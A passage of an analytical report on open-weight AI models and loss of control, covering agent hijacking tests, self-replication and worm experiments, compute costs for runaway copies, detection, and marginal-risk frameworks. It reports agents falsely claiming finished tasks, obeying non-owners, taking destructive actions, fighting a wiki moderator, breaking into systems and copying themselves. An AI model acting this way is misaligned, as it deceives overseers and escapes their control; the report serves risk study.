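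The survey covers only exposed servers, whose operators are probably less careful than others who run open-weight models. A server that advertises tool calling may have no tools connected to it. The 201 servers are about 0.1% of the total, but the scan could detect only instructions visible from outside, and it did not count models retrained to drop their refusals. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading open-weight models of 2026. For most of these servers, misuse by criminals is more plausible than an AI system escaping control.

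Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of how agents with wide permissions behave. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test of six OpenClaw agents, four using Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine and an email account, and could run any command. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, and didn't check that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents falsely reported that they had finished tasks. They also refused some requests, including requests to help fake the sender of an email.

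The agents showed little initiative. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents rarely used this to pursue a goal and usually asked for detailed instructions, even after being told to act independently. Scheduled tasks often failed for technical reasons, which may be part of the explanation, but fixing them made no visible difference. The study was designed to find failures, not to compare the two models, so it can't show whether the open-weight agents were harder to control. It does suggest that in early 2026, careless permissions were more likely to cause damage and confusion than to result in agents pursuing their own plans.

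### Agent hijacking

In an agent-hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its task. This is a form of misuse. If the attack succeeds, the operator loses control of the agent to the attacker, who could order it to spread and then lose control of it too. Hijacking tests also measure how firmly a model keeps to its operator's task.

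The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, has tested several open-weight models. In September 2025, it reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

A newer model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and selected the most effective for each situation, but none of those hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative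 because the second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' outer safeguards and the open-weight models without any, as someone might run them at home. The comparison is therefore realistic, but the added safeguards may account for part of the gap. An operator could close some of that gap by adding filters. CAISI also kept every model's trained safeguards in place, so the results don't cover retrained versions, which may be easier to hijack.

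Closed models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though success rates varied widely. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a robust model and try it on many weaker ones.

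OpenClaw's developers advise against using small models for agents that have tools or read material from strangers, because the risk of hijacking is "often too high". But most people can run only small models on their own hardware. A user who chooses one for privacy may therefore get an agent that is easier to hijack, though it can also do less once hijacked.

The largest open-weight models can do considerably more. British and American agencies had models carry out a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 17 and GLM-5.2 11. The later steps are longer and require more specialist knowledge, so K3 is further behind the leaders than the step counts suggest. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it to and given it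 initial access. CAISI calls its results for K3 preliminary. The test gave K3 a goal and initial access, and an agent with broad permissions inside a company would already have the access.

### Operators' incentives

Operators have good reason to keep their agents under control, because their own files, money and reputation are usually the first things at risk. A company whose agent deletes a database will tighten the agent's permissions or stop using it. This probably keeps the risk from most deployments low. In the invented example, the 900 ordinary copies of the open-weight model accounted for less than 2% of the expected events.

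Operators' self-interest is a weaker safeguard when the harm falls on other people. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, or very roughly 200 a day, and fought the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. The burden fell on the moderator, even though OpenAI had a reputation to protect and far more staff and money than most operators. The case shows that good incentives and ample resources can still fail to protect outsiders, and a hobbyist has far fewer resources. It does not show that people who run open-weight models are less responsible, because these agents, like those behind the Hugging Face intrusion, came from a closed laboratory.

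Even if most operators are cautious, their caution does nothing to restrain the agents that others run. If one in a thousand of the roughly 500,000 exposed OpenClaw installations ran a modified model with broad permissions and no supervision, there would be 500 such agents. Nobody knows the real proportion. Some of these operators would be careless, and others would want to see what an unsupervised agent does, as the creator of ChaosGPT apparently did.

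A few reckless operators are enough to cause a loss of control only if the model they run is capable of escaping it. With agents like those in Shapira and colleagues' study, recklessness mostly leads to leaks, wasted money and broken computers. But an operator who gave a weak agent full access to a server could easily replace its model with a stronger one and leave the permissions unchanged. Stix and colleagues recommend a new review whenever a more capable model is installed, but on a self-hosted system nobody else can check that the operator has done one.

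## Why released copies are hard to stop

Once a model is published, its developer can no longer patch, restrict, suspend or withdraw the copies that other people hold, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. Many operators will cooperate with the developer if a model is faulty, but an operator who wants to keep running it can ignore the developer.

### What the developer can still do

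Suppose a developer finds, a month after releasing an open-weight model, that the model sometimes disables the program that monitors it. The developer can publish a corrected version, and a company that uses the model for ordinary work has good reason to switch. But someone who has retrained the old version would have to repeat that work on the new one, and may not care about the flaw. The corrected version would therefore mostly replace copies used for ordinary work, which account for little of the risk in the invented example.

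While the developer works on a correction, it can only issue a warning. It could sue an operator who breaks the licence, but it would first have to identify the operator, and a lawsuit takes far longer than closing an account.

The developer of a closed model also has records to search. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. No one has comparable records for an open-weight model, because each operator keeps its own or none. Investigators could, however, download the same model and experiment on it without asking the developer.

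To withdraw an open-weight model, a developer can delete its files and ask hosting sites to do the same. This would deter casual users and make it slightly harder for an AI system to spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents had to copy a model onto other machines. In some runs the agents downloaded it, unprompted, from Hugging Face. Removing the files would have blocked that route. In most of the successful runs, however, the agents copied the weights from the machine they were already using. A hosting site would also have to find the modified versions, which people upload under many names.

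### From one copy to many

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing power and runs copies of itself without human direction. It is the main reason why being unable to recall released weights matters for loss of control, since an operator who can switch off one machine may not be able to switch off a hundred that belong to other people. Publishing the weights makes them available to download, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its own.

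Publishing the weights removes only that obstacle. The system still needs money for computing power, or a way to get it without paying. It has to install itself on each new machine and keep running for weeks or months, which includes recovering from crashes and paying bills. It also has to keep anyone who notices it from shutting it down.

METR examined these steps in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to large numbers of sufficiently capable agents supporting themselves this way. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud. The estimate suggests that there is enough money to support many copies, but it doesn't show whether AI agents could win that money from experienced criminals and keep it.

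Leading developers have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first made it a threshold for stronger safeguards, then a "checkpoint", and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. These changes came before or during a year when the experimental evidence became much stronger.

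### Experiments up to 2025

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could replicate themselves, Llama-3.1-70B in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, says that the models started running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem, and that the research had "some statistical gaps". In a 2025 study from the same university, researchers gave the smaller Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it succeeded 70% of the time.

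These results show that fairly weak models can install and start a language model, which many hobbyists do at home. The models did not have to pay for a computer, break into one or keep a copy running against anyone's wishes.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the replication process. Its 20 families of tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected server, installing them on new machines, and staying in operation. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives several examples of the tasks, including passing a simple identity check and creating a copy that can then do the same task.

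The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. That may be good enough for some steps, such as installation, where a failure does little harm and the agent can try again, but a failed identity check could alert someone. The institute also scored the steps separately, so RepliBench doesn't show whether a model could link them together.

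*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of loss of control and rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies it found pointed in opposite directions. Those studies may conflict less than they appear to, because the Fudan researchers gave their models the target machine, while RepliBench included the harder job of obtaining one. The review also covers only systems available by mid-2025, so it leaves out the strongest experiments.

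### The experiments of 2026

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents could keep themselves running. They ran each model as a service on a cluster, a group of computers under shared management, and told it to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. In 18 of 21 set-ups, the agent started new copies at least some of the time. In only seven did it ever complete the task by setting up a separate service that the process did not target. Two of those seven used open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, which succeeded in 50% of runs, and Qwen3-32B, which succeeded in 10%. Many of the other agents kept adding copies where the process would shut them down again.

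The agents had permission to start copies, and doing so is a normal way to keep a service available, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would replicate on its own initiative. The models also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The result does show that making copies was much easier for them than making copies that lasted.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step of breaking into the new machine. They told each agent to find a flaw in a website on another server, use it to gain access, and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

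| Agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals. This makes sense for the Qwen models, since anyone can remove their refusals, but it overstates what a customer could get GPT-5.4 to do. Success rates rose quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded in 6% of attempts, and GPT-5 had failed every time.

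Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where a real website rarely would. The researchers told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable hardware. They think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test this. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites another group of researchers who argue that the ability to copy itself doesn't make an agent dangerous, and its autonomy, persistence, goals and access matter far more.

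*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, on a larger and more varied network. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor and worked out a new attack for each machine. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in an isolated network. When it captured a machine with a suitable processor, it ran the model there and used it to direct copies of itself on weaker machines. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended.

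*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can hide. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. Conventional measures, such as isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws, would still block its spread.

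Anthropic's tests in October, in which GLM-5.2 carried out the whole process, were simplified in similar ways. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that some security steps were missing from the test. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. But it installed a much smaller model on them, with 8 billion parameters, which probably could not have continued the process by itself. Passing on notes about earlier installations raised the success rate of later ones from 45% to as much as 84%, so a spreading system might get better at installing copies over time.

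All these agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests, even though scores for the necessary skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried to copy themselves in other experiments, usually after researchers gave them a reason, such as the threat of replacement. With an open-weight model, a person can supply the instruction, so a runaway system could exist before any model tends to replicate on its own.

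How close AI agents are to replicating on their own depends on what counts as replication. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says that agents can't yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, citing work from 2025. Experiments since then have come closer. No experiment has combined finding machines on the open internet, paying for them or breaking into them, and surviving while defenders respond. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

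### Computing power as the main limit

Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be more copies than people after 33 hours. In practice, the system would run out of vulnerable machines with suitable processors long before then, so the supply of machines limits its growth much more than the speed of copying does. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade built to extrapolate from its results to the real world.

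Renting such machines costs much more for larger models. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one A100 processor, and $5 to $8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B, which runs on two H100s.

A leading open-weight model needs far more. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An operator might use 24 to leave some room for working memory. At the same price per processor, they would cost $60 to $96 an hour. This is a rough estimate from the model's size, and it would double if each parameter took a full byte.

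The number of copies that a monthly budget can support is

n = B / (730 × c)

where *B* is the budget, *c* is the hourly cost of one copy, and 730 is the number of hours in an average month.

| Model | Hardware | Cost per hour | Copies on $10,000 a month | Copies on $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | 6–13 | about 680–1,370 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | 1–2 | about 170–270 |
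| Kimi K3 (estimate) | 24 H100s | $60–96 | 0 | 14–22 |

The coding agent described earlier, with its budget of $10,000 a month, could run Kimi K3 for only four to seven days, but it could run several copies of the small Qwen model indefinitely. Each copy can answer several requests at once, so there could be more agents at work than copies.

If the hourly cost of a given level of ability drops to a quarter, the same budget supports four times as many copies. Something close to this happened in the Palisade experiment, where Qwen3.6-27B did better than the older Qwen3.5-122B on hardware that costs about a quarter as much. According to Air and colleagues, models the size of Qwen3.6-27B can also run on high-end consumer graphics cards, which people can buy instead of renting.

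An agent that supports itself must earn at least what it costs to run. For Qwen3.6-27B this is $24 to $48 a day, and for Kimi K3 roughly $1,400 to $2,300. Even the cheaper model would leave little profit to pay for new copies, because anyone else can download it and sell the same work, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of the computing power. A runaway system using an open-weight model would therefore have trouble growing by honest means, and fraud or stolen computing power would be more promising.

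Stolen computing power costs the system nothing, but much of the hardware that is easy to steal is weak. Zhou and Freeman's team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻, the model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Criminals have already hijacked such devices in large numbers, which may be why *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". One network of hijacked devices, Kimwolf, included more than 2 million at its peak. An AI system that controlled all of them could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but the devices together would have only as much computing power as about 40 H100s. At Palisade's prices, anyone can rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour.

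Such a system would be very hard to eradicate but would think very slowly. A system that captured servers with good processors would be much faster, but those servers are scarcer and their owners have more reason to notice. The trade-off weakens as small models improve. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters could already get another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

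### Detection and emergency response

Someone has to notice a runaway system before anyone can stop it. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Governments have no agreed list of warning signs. Open-weight models make detection harder because people can use and modify them with little or no oversight.

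Victims can't be relied on to notice break-ins. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into didn't notice. If an open-weight agent had done the same from someone's private server, and that person had kept no records, those two break-ins might never have been discovered.

A replicating system leaves traces such as large file transfers, network scanning and unusual activity on graphics processors, according to Air and colleagues. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about 119 gigabytes, but companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. The traces also differed from run to run. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry report in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while the agents needed an hour or less to make a copy.

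After detection, someone has to declare the incident an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for doing so. The developer of a closed model at least knows that it is responsible and whom to call. With an open-weight model, the first people to notice may be the staff of a small company who find a strange program on their server. They may treat it as ordinary malware, remove it and tell nobody. Somani and colleagues recommend better information sharing, mandatory reporting and tracking of computing resources. These measures matter more for open-weight models because no single company sees the whole pattern.

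Containment is the last stage. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and advise developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. The developer of an open-weight model can't apply such measures to other people's machines, but can help responders recognise the model and predict its behaviour. Responders can also rehearse with the published weights, though a heavily modified version might behave differently.

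### Could cloud companies and the police stop it?

A common reply is that ordinary institutions could deal with a runaway AI system. It would need computers, and most powerful computers belong to companies that know and bill their customers and can disconnect a machine within minutes. The police already investigate online fraud and dismantle networks of hijacked devices. A runaway system would also face opposition from the start, including from every company whose servers it had entered.

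For the largest open-weight models, this reply is fairly convincing. A system that needs 24 H100s for each copy could run in few places. It would have to rent the hardware, which leaves payment records, or take it over from an owner, who would probably notice that such expensive machines were being used for something else. Cloud companies could make this harder by checking who rents such machines, but the check would have to be stricter than the simple one in RepliBench, and companies in many countries would have to apply it.

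The reply is weaker for small models. A copy that needs only one graphics card could run in a home or small office, where no cloud company is involved and the owner may never check. Palisade's agent passed through four countries and three hosting companies in under three hours. Police in those countries would have needed far longer to agree on a joint operation. Still, responders don't have to find every copy at once if they can remove copies faster than the system replaces them. Zhou and Freeman's replicator would take days to double, which would give responders some time.

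At present, the models that would be hardest to find are also the least able to keep themselves running. This is the best reason to expect that ordinary institutions would cope, but it depends on how much hardware the smallest capable model needs. If one consumer graphics card becomes enough, checks on cloud customers will catch much less, and defenders will have to rely on fixing the flaws that let such a system spread.

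Even a successful shutdown would leave an open-weight model's weights in circulation. The developer of a closed model can keep it offline until they understand what went wrong. But a person who had deliberately set an open-weight system loose could start another from the same files, unless the police had found that person as well as the machines.

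## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Someone who wants to run an unsupervised agent without safeguards can already download models comparable to the next release. A new release adds only the risk that would not exist without it, which researchers call its marginal risk. The size of that risk depends on what people would otherwise have run.

### Six steps for judging misuse

Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in 2024. They set out six steps for anyone who argues that open models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

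1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, an open model that can describe dangerous viruses adds little risk if it only repeats what is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence for the fourth step. These studies may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models increased the risk.

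The framework can also show that a risk is large. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerably to the problem of sexual images made without consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and there were already real victims. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date even though the released model stays the same, as this second judgement shows. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which malicious users had automated such searches with an open model, but by 2026 researchers had built an experimental worm that used an open model to work out a new attack for each machine.

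Kapoor and colleagues limit their framework to intentional misuse and, in a footnote, set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios." They add that the framework does not cover unforeseen dangers.

### Applying the steps to loss of control

Most of the steps also apply to loss of control. The threat might be a modified agent that has full access to a server and that nobody is monitoring. The existing defences are cloud companies, security software and the police, and new ones could include rehearsals with the published weights. The second step, estimating the existing risk, is the difficult one.

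*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as rogue AI. It recommends measuring marginal risk mainly for the first kind. Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, so evaluators can subtract the earlier level of risk. There was no risk of losing control of AI before AI existed, so the marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the whole risk.

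A model's marginal risk of loss of control can be smaller than its total risk only if the comparison includes other AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "post-AI" baseline and finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use. A developer who reports a small marginal risk of loss of control without naming the baseline omits the most important part of the claim.

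### Four comparisons

The marginal risk of a release is

M = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where *R* is the total risk from everything the same people would run. In the invented example used earlier, 100 people ran modified copies of a new open-weight model with broad permissions and little supervision. Together these copies carried a risk of 0.025, or about 1 in 40. The table compares this figure with four versions of the world without the release, again using invented numbers.

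| Comparison | What the 100 operators would otherwise run | Risk without the release | Risk the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model | Nothing | 0 | 0.025 |
| An existing open model of similar ability | 90 would run an equally risky model, 10 nothing | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| A closed model open to the public | All 100 would use it through its developer's service | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| A closed model that may leak | Nothing, unless it leaks (a 10% chance) | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

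The first comparison suits a model that can do something no earlier model could. If similar models are already in circulation, it counts risks that would have existed anyway as effects of the release.

Comparison with the existing open model gives the lowest figure, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that 90% of the operators would have used the older model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a similar assumption about misuse holds only if people know about the alternative, can switch to it easily, and get no extra benefit from using both models together. Hobbyists who follow new releases probably meet the first two conditions, since many agent programs let them swap one model for another.

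The other assumption, that the older model is equally risky, is harder to defend because developers usually release a model when it is better than earlier ones. If each copy of the older model carried half the risk, the 90 operators would account for 0.01125, and the release would add 0.01375. That is more than five times the figure in the table, with the same share of people switching.

In the third comparison, the operators give a closed model the same broad permissions, so *b*, the chance that those permissions suffice for serious harm, stays at 0.1. They don't retrain the model, so *a*, the chance that it goes off course, is 0.001 instead of 0.005. Its developer can also notice trouble and close the account, which lowers *c*, the chance that nobody stops it in time, from 0.5 to 0.1. Each operator's risk is then 0.00001, so nearly all the risk of the open-weight model counts as added.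 But Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking the safeguards of closed models for granted. If the developer rarely notices trouble, the difference in risk shrinks. If the closed model is also much more capable, an open release that drew reckless operators away from it could lower the total risk.

The fourth comparison addresses the argument that closed weights will eventually leak. Bengio and colleagues say that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open ones, possibly without any of the safeguards, and that thieves would lack a company's legal and commercial reasons for caution. They doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, but as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

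Leaks are better documented. Meta's first LLaMA model spread beyond the people Meta had approved. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the largest Llama 3.1 model, which fits on a USB stick, reportedly leaked before its official release. When weights are already circulating, publishing them officially does little more than make them easier to find.

A theft would have the same effect as an open release only if the thief published the weights. A government or criminal group would have good reason to keep a valuable stolen model to itself, and in that case an open release would still make the model available to everyone else. Releasing a model a year before it would have leaked also gives people an extra year to run it. Developers who expect a theft could improve their security, though Bengio and colleagues say some of the necessary measures would take years.

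All of these comparisons apply to a real release, because some operators would otherwise have used an older open model, some a closed one, and some no model. The developer cannot reliably find out how many fall into each group.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose ten developers in turn release models like the one in the table's second row. Each release draws in 10 new reckless operators and adds a risk of 0.0025. The chance that at least one of these additions leads to a loss of control is

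1 − (1 − 0.0025)^10 ≈ 0.0247

This is almost as much as the 0.025 that a single such model would have added if no similar model had existed. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, while the number of reckless operators rose from 90 to 190.

The baseline rises along with the total. The first of the ten developers compares its model with a world that has 90 such operators and the last with a world that has 180, but both find the same marginal risk. The total grows faster if the models become more dangerous. If the same 100 people always switch to the newest model, and each model is 10% riskier than the last, their combined risk rises from 0.025 to about 0.065 after ten releases, though no single comparison shows an increase of more than 10%.

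Many researchers have raised this objection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope". OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

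Williams and colleagues argue that the accumulation of risk across models is a greater problem for loss of control than for misuse. A terrorist who already has one capable model may gain little from a second. But if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could carry nearly 2%. The total stays at 1% if people replace the first model with the second instead of running both, so the number of new users matters more than the number of models. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, but they offer no evidence for this.

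An open release can also affect the safeguards on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models added beyond that from competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable protections. OpenAI added that it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would stay more protective than the competitor. If a weakly protected open model led closed developers to relax their safeguards, some of the resulting risk would belong in the marginal risk of the open release, but none of the four comparisons in the table includes it.

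A small marginal risk can be a sign that the total risk is very high. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept helps institutions justify unacceptable risks, and the discussion there includes an example with three developers. If each has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. With only two of them, it is still 96%. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total, although each is extremely dangerous.

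Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without working in that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five operators liable.

The objection doesn't show that any particular release is a mistake, because in the example a developer who held back would lower the total by only 0.0025. The example also assumes that the earlier operators never stop, but many people lose interest in an old model or move to a hosted one. The objection does show that a rule allowing every small addition places no limit on the total. Such a rule can also encourage recklessness. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if developers count the models they expect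 from competitors, each may take more risk because it expects the others to do the same.

### The case for leaving loss of control out

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their November 2026 framework because they saw no "substantial evidence" that it is more likely with an open model than with a closed one. They did not deny that people could lose control of an AI system. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.ai.

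There is a good argument for this position, and it is stronger than the framework's one-sentence defense. A model that misbehaves without being told to can do so on its developer's servers as easily as on anyone else's. Open weights mainly give people more freedom to remove safeguards and issue dangerous instructions. The framework already covers misuse, such as ordering an agent to spread, and accidents, such as ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety training or flaws that spread from one model to many products. A separate entry for loss of control might therefore count the same cases twice. The experiments give this view some support, since agents with broad permissions have shown little initiative and the UK AI Security Institute has not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests.

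But a list of causes can leave out how long the harm lasts. Careless fine-tuning may produce both an agent that deletes a database and one that installs itself on other people's machines, yet only the second is hard to stop. Classifying both as accidents hides this difference in how hard they are to stop, which is the difference that open weights affect most.

Other parts of the framework also fit poorly with the exclusion. It bases thresholds on "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, which include loss-of-control risks. It also lists misalignment as a possible source of harm and describes open-weight models as widening the range of sources in every category. The two positions are compatible if the red lines are a precaution and the list of risks covers only what researchers have demonstrated. But a developer who follows the framework would have a red line for loss of control and no analysis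 of how a release might bring a model closer to it.

Z.ai has an interest in the answer because evidence that open-weight models raise the risk of losing control could lead to restrictions on its products. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. This is a reason to examine the exclusion closely, but it does not show bad faith. The framework containing the exclusion also describes the misuse of open models at length, which is just as inconvenient for Z.ai. The company also held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while selected security partners tested it.

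The lack of evidence matters more if a real effect would probably have produced some by now. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that open weights substantially raise the risk. If a real effect had a 90% chance of producing clear evidence by now, finding none should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

The true chance is probably closer to the lower figure. Few experiments have compared a model's behaviour towards its overseers before and after someone removed its safeguards, and an incident on a private server may leave no record that outsiders can see. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also noted that most research on open models does not measure marginal risk of any kind.

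Some safety researchers admit to a gap here. In the comments on *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, another LessWrong post, one person argues that the field has neglected futures in which operators skip basic precautions. A researcher replies that thinking about such operators is different from aiming technical work at them, and that their own work mostly concerns techniques a developer could use. That focus is reasonable, but those techniques can't reduce the risk from a copy whose operator won't install them.

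### Who should have to prove what

Other defenders of open models accept that AI could escape control but see the danger elsewhere. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the greatest threat is AI systems that build ever more powerful successors. danielms argues that current open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work alone for long enough, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power. danielms proposes stopping the most advanced development, which would not require banning open weights.

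This argument is mainly about priorities. An open release may still add to the danger even if closed laboratories are the greater source of it. The argument is also about current models, and would weaken if open models became capable of the same work.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* focuses more on the burden of proof. It argues that restrictions require strong evidence, and that current standards already favour closed developers because they grew out of those developers' practices. A company that controls access to its model can comply with licensing and liability rules much more easily than one that has released the weights.

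*Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite view, arguing that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping only the most capable models' weights private. It says that once such a model is released, the question is whether "the downstream ecosystem can still be controlled at all".

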